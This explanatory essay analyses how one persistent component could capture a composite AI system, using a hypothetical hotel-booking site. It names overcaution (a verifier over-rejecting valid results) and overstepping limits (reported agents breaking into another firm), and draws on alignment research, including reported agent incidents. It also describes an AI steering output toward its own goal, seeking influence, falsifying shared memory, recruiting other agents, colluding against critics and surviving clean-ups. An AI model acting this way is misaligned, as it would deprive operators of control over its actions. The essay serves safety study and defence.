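# Capture of a Composite AI System by One Goal-Directed Component

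## What it means for one part to capture a composite system

A composite AI system consists of several AI components that exchange work or messages, with no single component in full command. Developers build such systems to divide a long job among specialised parts. Anthropic describes a small system in which a planner, a generator and an evaluator built full applications over coding sessions of several hours, passing context between sessions in structured files. Capture occurs when one component regularly brings the system's output into line with that component's own goal, against the purpose the operator assigned.

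Suppose a company runs a hotel-booking website and uses ten AI services to maintain it. A planner splits each request into tasks. A researcher looks up documentation, two coders write software, a tester runs it, and a reviewer accepts or rejects each change. A deployment service puts accepted changes on the live site, a scheduler decides what runs when, a purchasing service buys computing time, and a report writer sends the company a weekly summary. All ten read from and write to one shared memory. Nine of them stop when they finish a task, but the purchasing service, through some mistake in its setup, pursues the goal of increasing the computing capacity it controls and continues to do so after each order goes through.

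### Bounded and persistent components

The nine well-behaved services fit a definition from the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he pictured advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each optimised "to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His standard example is translation, where a system takes in text, returns a translation, and stops. Translating well may require a great deal of knowledge about history and chemistry, so the bounds apply to the task and the resources it uses, not to the system's knowledge or intelligence. The glossary of the online forum LessWrong contrasts a service in this sense with an agent that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

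The purchasing service falls between the two. Its skill is narrow, and it may even have a strict weekly budget, but finishing a task never completes its goal. A "persistent component" here means a part that keeps pursuing one goal across tasks, rounds or setbacks. It need not be more intelligent than the other parts.

The component also does not need to run all the time. Drexler points out that AI systems, unlike organisms, do not have to exist continuously, since an operator can start them on demand. The simplest way for a goal to persist is in a process that never ends, but it can also persist in stored notes. Language-model agents keep no state of their own between sessions. According to *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, developers add memory partly to keep an explicit high-level goal available to an agent that would otherwise drift away from it. The purchasing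 service could therefore shut down after every order and resume pursuing its goal after reading its own file.

A goal can pass to an agent that never had it, much as OpenAI's agents left notes for later agents in July 2026. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) gave one agent an improper goal that it could not yet act on, then started a second agent with ordinary instructions and access to the same memory. The first agent recorded the goal in its notes and the second acted on it in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions stated the goal explicitly, and in 18% when they described only what the agent valued. Some goals persisted through 100 sessions of unrelated work. Because the experimenters planted the goals, these figures measure how reliably an existing goal spreads, not how often one arises. They also mean that a "persistent component"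 may be a series of short-lived agents that share a file.

### Disruption, extraction and steering

A persistent component can affect the other nine services to quite different degrees.

In a case of disruption, the purchasing service lets the contract for the test servers lapse, so the tester cannot run and no change reaches the live site. In a case of extraction, it buys twice the capacity that the tasks need and keeps the surplus. The company still gets the website it asked for, but at a higher price. In a case of steering, the purchasing service fills the shared memory with notes on how cheap capacity has become and how well computation-heavy designs have worked. The planner begins to favour features that need a lot of computing, the coders choose wasteful designs, and the report writer presents the rising usage as growth. The company then receives a website whose design serves the purchasing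 service's goal.

Only steering is full capture. To block the work, a component needs a single point that the work cannot go around, and it can be quite ignorant of what the other services do. The result is also the same every time: nothing ships. That adds no capacity to the purchasing service's stock. To steer, the component has to get other services to produce particular things, over and over, including when the company's requests change. This is a much harder feat, and evidence that a component can jam a system is poor evidence that it can run one. (Disruption may of course do the company more harm than steering would. Capture is a claim about who directs the output, and severity is a separate matter.)

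The distinction between disrupting a system and capturing it is harder to apply in two cases. First, a component might have the goal of making the website fail, so that disruption fully achieves its goal. It still has not captured the system, because the other nine services are producing nothing for it. The second case, selective blocking, is harder. A reviewer that rejects every change has disrupted the system, but if it lets through only changes that send payments through one supplier, it has steered the system, since only those changes ever reach the live site. A component can use a veto to steer when it can distinguish between proposals and the other services keep making them.

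### Three kinds of incoherence

A composite system's aims may not fit together the way a single well-organised agent's do. The general term for this is "incoherence", which covers three conditions that could matter in different ways to a component trying to capture the system.

Incoherence is cyclic when the system's choices form a loop, which can happen even if each component ranks the options consistently. Say the planner, the tester and the reviewer vote on three designs, A, B and C. The planner ranks them A, B, C; the tester ranks them B, C, A; and the reviewer ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

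Scattered incoherence means that the parts pursue unrelated aims. The coders aim for fast delivery, the tester for few failures, the researcher for complete documentation, and the report writer for a short report. The parts need not be in conflict, but their aims don't follow from any overall aim. There is also no obvious way to construct one because, as Drexler notes, no canonical method exists for adding up the utilities of different agents, the numbers that express how much each agent values each outcome.

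In the unstable kind, choices change from one occasion to the next. The company sends the same request on Monday and on Thursday and gets two different designs, because whichever coder picks up the task first chooses the design. Each choice may be sensible and may even follow from a clear ranking, but the ranking belongs to a different component each time.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ran a simulation that shows how instability affects the description of a group as one agent. Five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, each chose a pollution level by vote. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as a single decision-maker. They compared these predictions with a baseline forecast that ignored the change. When the voting rule picked the level with the greatest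 total benefit to the citizens, the single-agent model cut the error by 95.0%, as expected, because the single-agent description is exact by construction under that rule. The model cut the error by 88.6% under median voting, although the construction didn't guarantee this. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for the whole country, the model did 9.3% worse than the baseline.

The researchers did not simulate a country in which the draw falls on the same citizen every time, but their equations imply that such a country would again become predictable, behaving as a single agent with that citizen's preferences. A captured group can therefore look as coherent as a well-governed one, so finding that a composite behaves like one agent does not establish whose goal it pursues.

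### Telling capture from a shared goal

The simulation applies a more general test. Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent when a model that treats the group as one rational, goal-directed agent correctly predicts what the group does, including what it does after someone changes the mechanisms inside it. They start from a detailed causal model with the individual members and their decision rules, and compare it with a coarse model that has one agent in the members' place. In slightly simplified notation, the coarse model is valid if

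$$P_{\text{detailed}}(\tau(V);\, y) \;=\; P_{\text{coarse}}(V^*;\, \omega(y))$$

for every intervention $y$ that the comparison covers. $V$ stands for the detailed events (orders, code, releases) and $V^*$ for the coarse ones. The function $\tau$ translates events from the detailed description to the coarse one, and $\omega$ does the same for interventions on the decision rules. In words: change a rule in the detailed model and translate the outcome, or translate the change first and apply it to the coarse model, and the probabilities should agree. This asks for more than a good fit to past logs. The researchers also set aside trivial agents. Anything at all, a stone included, "maximises" a utility that is the same for every outcome, so a non-trivial agent has to behave differently when its circumstances change.

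The main example is the actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. The critic predicts the reward each action will bring, and its only goal is to keep its prediction error small. The actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part is maximising the actual reward. But an accurate critic's prediction equals the expected reward, so the actor picks the action with the highest expected reward, and the pair behaves as a single agent that maximises it. A composite can therefore have a goal that none of its parts has.

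Members can also share a goal and still not form a single agent. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always take the outcome worth 2, but two separate agents can get stuck choosing 0 because neither gains by switching alone.

The paper also proves that a group is not a non-trivial agent if every member's decision rule stays fixed whatever happens to the rules elsewhere, and the coarse description loses no information about the group's inputs. Nine services that apply fixed procedures would satisfy the condition on decision rules. Adding a purchasing service that adapts its strategy to how the others work breaks that condition, so the proof no longer applies to the ten together.

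*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* does not test for capture, but its method of intervening on a system's parts suggests a way to do so. An investigator could first replace the suspected component with a bounded service that does the same job. Deleting the component would be a poor test, because a system with no purchasing service might fail whether or not it had been captured. The investigator could then restore the original component, give it a different goal, and observe how the system's output changes. If the purchasing service has captured the system, the replacement should bring the output back to what the booking site needs, and the new goal should shift the output to serve that goal. If the services formed their goal together, neither change should affect the output much.

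A component has captured a composite system only if giving the component a new goal moves the system's output toward that goal. If the critic in an actor-critic pair switches from predicting rewards to predicting penalties, for example, the pair will start to seek high penalties. But the critic's own goal is only to predict penalties accurately, so it has not captured the pair, even though it greatly influences what the pair pursues.

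A system can also drift toward something that resembles a goal when neither a member nor the group is aiming at it. Drexler calls such drifts tropisms, after the way plants bend toward light, and attributes them to local incentives. For example, each coder might ask for slightly more computing than it needs as a margin of safety, and the company's bill would climb just as it does under a scheming purchasing service. The bill would then keep climbing even after the company replaced the purchasing service.

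### Telling capture from management

A planner that assigns all the work also directs the output, and the company may have installed it to do that. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) describes centralised systems, in which a core agent manages the whole task, as an ordinary design, alongside decentralised systems of equals and hybrids. Management does not require an open-ended goal. Drexler lists selecting services, supplying them with resources and monitoring their quality among the tasks that are bounded in scope and duration.

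A legitimate manager and a captor differ in how they respond when the company changes the assignment, say from more bookings to fewer cancellations. The manager redirects the work accordingly, while the captor keeps bending it toward its old goal under the new assignment's name. Giving the suspected component another goal cannot distinguish the two, because a legitimate planner with a new goal would also change what the whole system does. That experiment detects power over the output, which both have.

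| Change the company makes | If one component has captured the system | If the services formed the goal together | If the component is a legitimate manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the component with a bounded one that does the same job | Output returns to the assigned purpose | Output keeps its direction | Little changes |
| Give the component another goal | Output follows the new goal | Little changes | Output follows the new goal |
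| Give the whole system another assignment | Output still serves the component's goal | Output still serves the group's goal | Output follows the new assignment |

These experiments would be less clear-cut in practice. A captor's notes may remain in shared memory after the captor is replaced, as work by Das and colleagues suggests. An operator who replaces only the component could then see no change and wrongly clear that component. If two components had the same improper goal, each could make up for the loss of the other, and replacing either one alone would reveal nothing.

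Giving a component another goal can itself be difficult, because a new instruction does not guarantee a new goal. In experiments reported in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers let agents pursue profit in a simulation, then rewrote their instructions to favour an environmental goal. They counted an agent as having switched only if its last ten steps departed strongly from profit-seeking. The thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at switching, but recent models in general remained susceptible to influence from inherited context. An operator would therefore have to check that the component's goal had changed before drawing conclusions from the output.

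Measures of coordination alone would not replace these interventions. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) uses information theory to distinguish an integrated group of agents from a loose collection, so far on a single task. A high score would show that the ten services work as a unit, but not whether the purchasing service caused them to do so.

The remaining questions are whether one persistent component that starts with an ordinary share of the work can steer a system whose other parts are bounded, and whether incoherence in the whole system helps or hinders that component.

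## Why one persistent part might take over

The case for expecting capture comes in pieces, from authors who were mostly arguing about something else. In the order in which the events would happen, it runs like this:

1. Some of the work needs long-range planning, so one component acquires the ability to plan.
2. That component keeps pushing in one direction, while the others finish their tasks and stop.
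3. It gathers influence through shared memory, through work it delegates, and through the access that its usefulness earns.
4. The other components comply, because developers built them to accept assignments.
5. When operators clean up, they remove the less persistent strays and leave the more persistent ones.

### Why one part would learn to plan

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed several research plans, including Drexler's services proposal, and explained why he thought most of them missed the hardest part of making advanced AI safe. He wrote the review as an exchange, supplying both sides himself, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding the plans in important ways.

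His objection is a dilemma. Suppose developers split their AI into separate services, or silos, each handling a fragment of some difficult job. Perhaps no silo contains what he calls "the heart of intelligence", and then the whole collection is too weak to matter. Otherwise one silo contains enough general intelligence to bring the entire alignment problem with it, meaning the problem of getting a highly capable AI to pursue the goals its developers intended. (Drexler has replied that his proposal never assumed any limit on a part's intelligence.)

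Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) had already made a version of this argument as a matter of degree. Making each service less powerful makes it easier to keep safe but harder to combine with others into something that can compete with a single unified agent. Ngo also suggests that the planning would end up in an overseer that combines the services for tasks nobody foresaw, which it needs a broad understanding of the world to do well. Developers can train a translator on short, separate episodes, which gives it no incentive to optimize for anything beyond the current text. But an overseer has to carry out and monitor complex plans, so its training episodes would probably have to be arbitrarily long.

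On the hotel-booking site, this reasoning points to the planner. To meet a request to double bookings within a year, the planner has to choose features, schedule the work and check results months later, and the purchasing service does none of that. Ngo's argument therefore gives much more reason to expect capture by a component that already directs the others than by one with an ordinary share of the work.

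Commercial pressure also favors persistent agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how AI agents would treat the possibility of human override, calls the market's pull toward such agents an empirical fact that the services model has to explain away. It also concedes that its argument applies only where agents actually persist. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another firm during a security test. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists among its lessons that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment.

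Soares's objection does not show that one part would take over, because a silo could contain the whole alignment problem without controlling the other silos. When he returns to Drexler later in the same piece, he worries that AI systems built without silos will improve rapidly and end the world before humans with siloed ones can prevent it. That race between systems could happen without any part capturing the system it belongs to.

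Being able to plan also doesn't make a part persistent. The planner could draw up a plan for the year, hand it over and stop. In Drexler's scheme, a service that optimises for a bounded task does no long-term planning of its own, so it generally lacks the intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, that would help with almost any long-term goal. The case for a takeover therefore needs a further argument for why a part that can plan would keep pursuing a goal.

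### How a part comes to have a goal of its own

*Subsystem Alignment* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, offers one explanation of why a persistent part might take over. The essay belongs to a series on "embedded agency", the study of agents that are made of parts and exist inside the world they reason about. Subsystem alignment means making sure the parts of an agent don't work against each other, and Demski and Garrabrant describe three ways this can fail.

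Splitting a task creates subgoals. An agent that designs houses may set up a part to design stairs, and that part should care about stairs only in the context of houses. But the part exists to make the problem smaller, so it cannot represent the whole goal of house-building. The designer has to direct it toward that goal indirectly, through some measure of success, and the part may then learn to convince the wider system that the stairs are good instead of making good stairs.

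The remaining source of trouble is the search that developers rely on when nobody knows how to write a component by hand. They search a huge space of possible programs for one that performs well, which is roughly what training a neural network does. For a rich enough problem, the search may find a program that is itself intelligently optimising for something, which Demski and Garrabrant call a mesa-optimizer. The search keeps such a program only if pursuing its objective also serves the original one on the cases the search checks. In other cases, the two objectives can conflict. They compare this with evolution, which in some sense selects for reproduction but produced people who want many other things.

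*Subsystem Alignment* treats parts designed entirely by humans as a fairly small worry and places the danger in parts produced by trial and error. Every component built on a language model is of the second kind. The essay also states that powerful mesa-optimizers will have an incentive to become agents, but refers to other writers for the reason. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the opening argument assumes parts with long-term goals. A part could instead pursue its subgoal for a limited time, or with a restricted set of actions. Shah said that when he writes a blog post, he just tries to write a good one, and doesn't recheck every word or compress every sentence as a true maximiser of post quality would.

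Something like the stairs problem already occurs. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "goal drift", in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task. A common form in multi-agent systems is over-rejection, where a verifier rejects results that already satisfy the task because it gives too much weight to admitting only answers beyond doubt. Such a verifier disrupts the system without steering it, and it may well stop after each verdict, so it is evidence that components can have the wrong priorities but not that they persist.

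Garrabrant once sketched how a part with a harmless job could capture a whole system. His example is an agent with one subsystem that keeps an accurate map of the world and others that use the map to decide what to do. A reader asked how the mapping subsystem could be too strong. In the comments on *Subsystem Alignment*, Garrabrant answered that it might falsify the map slightly, in a way that led the other parts to give it more control. It could then use that control to destroy whatever was surprising, which would make the world more predictable and its map very accurate. He called this "pretty unrealistic". He thought a system was much more likely to go off in some random direction than to be captured by a part that the programmers had put in deliberately and that stably pursued what they had specified.

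### How influence builds up

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is the main source on what a persistent component does once it exists. Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes "influence-seeking" patterns, which tend to expand their own influence. His examples include organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. If such patterns appear in a large complex system, they can come to dominate its behaviour unless competition or deliberate suppression prevents this.

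He expects machine learning to produce influence-seeking AIs because training selects for good performance. An AI that seeks influence has good reason to perform well in training, since that is how it gets deployed and trusted, so it earns the same high scores as an AI that simply does what its developers want. He says he does not know how often training would find an influence-seeker. Many different goals lead to seeking influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target, which suggests that influence-seekers are common. But training changes a model gradually, and might settle on roughly the right behaviour before the model is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. On balance, he thinks it "very plausible" that influence-seekers would arise by default.

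Christiano expects such a system to gain influence early on mostly by being useful, giving sensible recommendations so that people consult it more widely. The purchasing service could do the same by forecasting prices accurately. The planner would begin to request a forecast before choosing a design, then an assessment of the design itself, and each step would be reasonable.

A rough calculation shows why a steady push matters even if it is weak. Suppose that on every task each of the nine bounded services nudges the website's design by one unit, toward more computing or toward less, as if by coin toss. Independent nudges largely cancel, so after $n$ tasks they typically add up to about

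$$\sqrt{9n} = 3\sqrt{n}$$

units in one direction or the other. A purchasing service that nudges by only 0.3 units per task, but always toward more computing, contributes $0.3n$. The two are equal at 100 tasks. After 10,000 tasks the steady push has contributed 3,000 units and the other nine together about 300.

The calculation assumes that nudges accumulate and that nobody corrects the total. It also assumes that the bounded services are unbiased, but coders who each add a margin of safety are biased. That kind of drift stops when someone blocks it, whereas a persistent component such as the purchasing service looks for another route.

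Christiano thinks it would be hard to stop such a component by rewarding good conduct. If operators give more influence to systems that seem straightforward, then seeming straightforward becomes the best way to get influence. He thinks training a system in separate pieces rather than end to end may help prevent influence-seeking from emerging, because people can follow the reasoning better. But once influence-seeking has emerged, he thinks "a messy distributed world" gives it more opportunities.

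His forecast has only partly held up. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well on tasks, but that this misbehaviour is "still somewhat incoherent". A companion piece, *Fitness-Seekers*, describes a wider family of AIs, most of which care about scores or rewards in some form. The AI that wants influence over how developers deploy it is only one member of that family. An AI that cares only about its score on the current task has no reason to build up influence for the next one. It resembles a badly behaved bounded component more than Christiano's growth-obsessed company.

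### How it recruits the others

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Will Anderson, research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, starts with groups of agents and explains how recruitment could arise without assuming that the agents want influence. He divides the argument into formation, drift and selection, and credits its core to a post by Hu and Mallen on the risk of takeover by swarms of agents.

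Formation is the best supported of these. An ambitious goal takes more computing power, intelligence and permissions than a modest one, so an agent with such a goal is less likely to succeed alone and more likely to try to persuade or coerce others into helping. The purchasing service could buy one extra server by itself, but if it wanted to double its capacity every month, it would soon reach its budget limit and need the planner to request more. Anderson adds that as agents become more capable, the ones that still get stuck will increasingly be those with the most ambitious goals, so the groups that form will tend to have those goals. OpenAI's agents seem to have sought each other out in July 2026 mainly after getting stuck, which is consistent with this explanation.

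Drift is the idea that a group's goals become more ambitious over time. If agents occasionally pick up new goals, the more ambitious ones give their holders more reason to seek influence, and so spread further. Anderson calls this more speculative, and the July agents did not show it. They kept the modest aim of getting the answers to their test. He says it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread any better after accounting for how often their holders try to spread them.

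One part can take over this way only if the others agree to help, and the case that they would rests on how developers train agents. OpenAI describes a setup in which most agents are meant to work in isolation, but a model can delegate work to other agents in some training and evaluation samples. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes such training, in which agents learn to work under an orchestrator, played an important part in making its agents defer to one another. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) recounts that in the July incident, one agent passed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources, which then assigned jobs to the rest.

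An agent that takes orders from an orchestrator will not necessarily take them from anyone else. The coders on the booking site expect assignments from the planner. The purchasing service can direct them only if they fail to check where an assignment comes from, or if it works its own goals into the planner's assignments. Anderson leaves open how readily agents will abandon their own task for one that a group gives them. He would be less worried if most of the deference came from training as subagents than if the agents had learned to collude as a general strategy.

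### What clean-ups leave behind

Finally, Anderson argues that any process that removes rogue groups will select for those with the most persistent goals. The removal can be deliberate, through monitoring, or accidental. For example, OpenAI cleared its agents' original message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set up another. Biologists study similar selection among the cells of a body.

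The effect can be strong. Imagine 1,000 stray processes in a system, of which 100 survive any given clean-up with a probability of 90% and the other 900 with a probability of 20%. After three clean-ups about 73 of the persistent ones remain and about 7 of the others:

$$100 \times 0.9^3 \approx 73, \qquad 900 \times 0.2^3 \approx 7.$$

The persistent strays have gone from 10% of the total to 91%, but the total has fallen from 1,000 to about 80. Clean-ups raise the share of persistent strays, but the number of persistent strays grows only if the survivors multiply between clean-ups. If an operator restarted every component and wiped the shared memory, all the strays would have the same poor odds of surviving, so the clean-up would do little to favour the persistent ones.

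Persistence does not imply ambition, although Anderson also predicts that the groups that survive will be more covert and more persistent, "and thus more ambitious". An agent can pursue a modest goal stubbornly, as the July agents did when they rebuilt their board in order to pass a test. Repeated clean-ups might leave an operator with components that are very hard to remove but have only modest goals.

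### What the argument takes for granted

The five steps rest on several premises that their authors defend to very different degrees.

One requirement is that the captor understands the whole system well enough to direct it. Soares and Ngo argue that a part that does general planning would have this understanding. Christiano mostly assumes it, expecting machine learning to produce systems with a detailed understanding of the world. Anderson's recruiter needs less, because an agent can ask for help without knowing how the whole system works. But steering a company's website month after month requires far more understanding than asking for help with one task, and none of these writers explains how a narrow component like the purchasing service would acquire it.

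The captor must also be able to reach the other parts. Christiano asserts that a more complex world offers ever more channels for doing so. Anderson points more concretely to the many agents that work in the same environment, such as an AI company's single code repository, where one bad influence can affect all of them. But nostalgebraist, commenting on *Subsystem Alignment*, described a model he worked on whose only output was to show a user some subset of a list of items. He said that not much could go wrong even if a superhuman intelligence replaced it, as long as the output was still limited to that. A component's reach therefore depends on how the parts are connected, and the booking site is an easy target partly because all ten services write to one memory.

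No one in this group directly defends the premise that the other parts do not tell each other what they notice. If the coders, the tester and the planner each noticed that every recent recommendation favoured more computing, and told each other, the purchasing service would find it harder to take over. Christiano comes closest to a defence when he claims that attempts at suppression, which he calls "immune systems", fail once the influence-seeker can outthink them. In the comments on his essay, Ngo doubted that influence-seekers would cooperate in bringing about a catastrophe, because those with the most influence would have the most to lose and so would police each other. A composite with a single persistent component has no such rivals, so the bounded parts would have to do the policing. Communication alone does not guarantee that they will. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents treated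 their peers' attacks as a reason to carry on.

Finally, most of the arguments assume that the captor is more capable than the parts around it, although it is supposed not to need much of an advantage. Soares's dangerous silo has general intelligence that the others lack, and Christiano's influence-seeker has to outthink whatever is meant to suppress it. Demski and Garrabrant warn about designs that are safe only while the parts stay similarly powerful, and they advise against relying on being able to outsmart one's own components. Only the recruitment argument works among equals, and research on groups of language models gives it some support. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) treats influence as separate from being right, and cites experiments in which a committed minority of scripted agents overturned a naming convention that the rest had settled on. However, a minority is usually more than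 one agent, and unlike the coders and the tester on the booking site, the other agents had no assigned purpose that gave them a reason to keep the old name.

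## Why a system of bounded parts might resist

The argument that one component could take over assumes that the other parts comply with requests, don't report what they notice and are less capable than it is. Drexler argues that developers don't have to build such a system and have ordinary practical reasons to build a different one. His definition of a bounded service fits nine of the ten services on the booking site. He was writing in 2019 about superhuman AI in general, and some of his reasoning applies better than the rest to a single composite system.

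### Agents as one product among many

Drexler regards agents as one class of AI product among many, and he argues against the view that AI research ends in one general agent that keeps improving itself. Anyone who can build a self-improving agent can use the same techniques to build equally capable systems that design, test and critique, and he expects most of those to come first. By the time a troublesome agent appeared, other systems would already match its abilities.

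A captor's ability gives it less power over the system when others can match that ability. Drexler discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "superpower", which means an ability that far exceeds the combined abilities of everyone else. At most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. The purchasing service might forecast computing prices very well, but if the company can hire an equally good second forecaster, it can compare the two forecasts and look for a slant.

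Drexler also thinks that ordinary engineering works against hidden plans. When developers optimise a system for a bounded task and penalise it for the resources it uses, they remove whatever the task doesn't need. A well-optimised component, he writes, will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This effect depends on what the developers measure, though. For example, a company that penalises its purchasing service for shortages but never for surplus is training it to overbuy.

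Equal ability does not protect the company by itself either. The planner and the coders could be as clever as the purchasing service and still never look at its orders, because nobody gave them that job. Drexler concedes that his approach mitigates but does not solve the problem of controlling general agents, that no clear line separates a safe service from an unsafe agent, and that abundant AI services would make dangerous agents easier to build.

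### Why collusion might fail

Setting one AI system to check another achieves nothing if the two collude. Drexler's answer to this worry concerns question-answering systems, or "oracles", of superhuman ability, and he allows from the start that any of them might have a reason to deceive. In outline, he reasons as follows:

1. A deceptive answer gets through only if the systems that check it join in the deception or miss it.
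2. Whether a group of systems can keep up a deception depends on five circumstances: their number, how many defectors the plan can survive, how similar they are, whether they meet repeatedly and can watch each other, and how much they know about all this.
3. Developers control all five, because they decide how many systems to build, how to train them and what each one sees.
4. The choices that make collusion hard also tend to improve the answers, so developers have reason to make them anyway.
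5. A set of systems can therefore be trustworthy even if no single member is.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Design choice that has this effect |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Ask several systems for competing proposals |
| A plan that survives some defectors | A plan that fails unless everyone joins | Use varied critics, any one of which can expose a bad answer |
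| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives | Give proposers and critics conflicting jobs |
| Repeated decisions that everyone can observe | Single decisions, mostly unobserved | Run fixed systems with no memory of earlier problems |
| Shared knowledge of these circumstances | Ignorance of many of them | Tell each system only what its task requires |

The argument for resistance depends mainly on collusion being sensitive to defectors. Suppose each critic, working independently, has a 30% chance of spotting a slanted proposal. The chance that $k$ critics all miss it is $0.7^k$, which is about 3% for ten critics. In a later forum comment, Drexler wrote that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among humans, and that with AI systems "intentional diversity can almost guarantee failures of AI-to-AI alignment".

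Copies of one model may not supply that diversity. If the ten critics always react alike, they all miss the slant 70% of the time, the same as a single critic. If they react alike in half of all cases and independently in the other half, they all miss it about 36% of the time. Different instructions will make copies behave somewhat differently, but Drexler doesn't measure how much. The OpenAI agents that cooperated in July 2026 all came from one developer.

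Very capable systems might also work out that they would all gain by cooperating, despite any obstacles the developers put in the way. In a footnote, Drexler considers an extreme case in which almost isolated systems infer that others like them exist and reason their way to a joint deception. He replies that such systems would also infer that systems unlike them exist, including hostile judges, and would correctly conclude that deception is risky or infeasible. That seems right if the judges really are different, but if every judge is a copy of the system it judges, each system would conclude by the same reasoning that its judges are probably allies.

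A more basic difficulty is that capture doesn't require collusion. Drexler observes that a fixed function cannot negotiate or adapt its behaviour to another agent's purpose. But it will still process whatever it receives. False prices in the shared memory would mislead an honest planner without any agreement between the two services. A part that never adapts may even be easier to steer this way, since the captor can learn how it responds and rely on that. Critics can catch false prices only if they get prices from another source, so telling each system only what its task requires may hamper honest critics as much as conspirators.

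The booking site meets few of Drexler's conditions. It has ten services but only one reviewer, so a captor that wins over or fools the reviewer needs no wider conspiracy. Decisions recur, and the shared memory lets every service see how the others work. The company could use Drexler's argument to identify repairs, such as adding reviewers from other suppliers, but the argument offers little reassurance about the site as built.

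### Separating proposal, judgement and action

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler later turned these ideas into a way of organising large jobs. In an "open agency", generative models produce a variety of plans on request, and other models help to compare and criticise them. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets, while independent monitors check the results and guide revisions. The system receives its goals as prompts and discards most of the plans it produces. He thinks the scheme best suits long jobs that need several skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

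Under this scheme, the purchasing service would only propose orders. Other models would propose rival orders, critics would compare them all, and a different agent would place the winning order within a fixed limit. Because another system executes the plan, the proposer has to write it out, which also lets people inspect it. Drexler regards a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection. A biased proposer would have to win the comparison repeatedly to steer the site.

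One reader objected in the comments that aligned parts don't necessarily make an aligned whole, because there would be immense pressure throughout the system to obtain a larger budget. Another replied that the model that proposes a plan doesn't get to carry it out, so it can't divert the work to its own ends. The second reader also suggested putting each question to 10 or 20 models and looking for disagreement, which would take roughly 10 to 20 times as much computation.

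That reply deals with a proposer that hijacks its own plan, but it doesn't address the budget problem. If the planner, the coders and the critics all do their jobs better with more computing, they will approve larger orders because the orders seem justified to them. The purchasing service would then get much of what it sought without overcoming any resistance.

Drexler's model also separates roles without requiring separate systems. He says that large models of any ability could fill any or all of the roles. A company might have one model write the plans, judge them and carry them out, with different instructions for each role. The division would still limit what each copy can see and do, but the critics would lose much of the independence that the case against collusion relies on.

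### No seat to seize

A system may also resist capture if no single component decides what it does. A captor would have to capture the planner, the coders and the reviewer separately, and then capture any replacement the company brings in. Drexler argues that crediting a diffuse collection of services with a "will" is like crediting an economy or an ecosystem with one. This may be a useful view, but it doesn't make the collection equivalent to an agent. He adds that a client of several agents can choose to talk to one of them or to its competitor, which nobody can do with a single mind.

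Few working systems are likely to be that diffuse. Drexler's own full range of services includes one that coordinates the others and gives users a seamless interface to them. On the booking site, a captor that firmly controlled the planner, the reviewer or the shared memory would have much of the control it would get from capturing a central decision-maker.

### Recruits that don't last

Short-lived parts are poor accomplices. A human conspirator can build up trust, or debts, over years. A coder service that stops after each task and keeps no memory can hold neither, so the purchasing service has to recruit its successor from nothing, and every attempt risks exposure. Suppose an attempt has a 2% chance of raising an alarm, and the captor needs three helpers. If the helpers are permanent, it makes three attempts and stays hidden with probability $0.98^3 \approx 0.94$. If they vanish after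 every task, 100 tasks require 300 attempts, and the probability falls to

$$0.98^{300} \approx 0.002.$$

A shared memory removes most of this protection. Like the goals that Das and colleagues planted, one persuasive note can outlast the agent that wrote it and reach every later coder, so the captor may need to recruit only once. Drexler lists restarting a system from a saved state as one way to control what it retains, but on the booking site that would help only if the company also cleared the shared memory.

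The calculation also assumes that each attempt carries an independent risk of detection and that somebody responds to an alarm. The risks may not be independent, because a copy of a coder that saw nothing wrong with the first request will probably see nothing wrong with the three-hundredth. Forgetting also weakens the defence, since a coder that sees one recommendation for more computing cannot tell that it is the fortieth in a row.

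### Madison's factions

James Madison gave an earlier version of the view that many competing groups obstruct any one of them. In *Federalist No. 10*, a 1787 essay supporting the proposed US Constitution, he defines a faction as a group of citizens, whether a minority or a majority, who share a passion or interest opposed to the rights of others or to the good of the whole community. Madison thought that removing the causes of faction would mean destroying liberty or giving everyone the same opinions, so he concluded that a government has to control the effects.

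The majority can vote down a minority faction. Madison writes that such a faction "may clog the administration, it may convulse the society", but that it cannot carry out its designs under the forms of the Constitution. In the terms used for the booking site, it can disrupt the government but not steer it.

Madison worried more about a majority faction, and his remedy was a larger republic. It takes in more parties and interests, which makes it less likely that a majority will share a motive for oppressing the rest. Even if a majority does share one, its members will find it harder to discover their own strength and act together. Madison adds that people with dishonourable aims distrust one another, and that the distrust grows with the number who have to agree. Drexler's case against collusion relies on numbers and diversity in much the same way.

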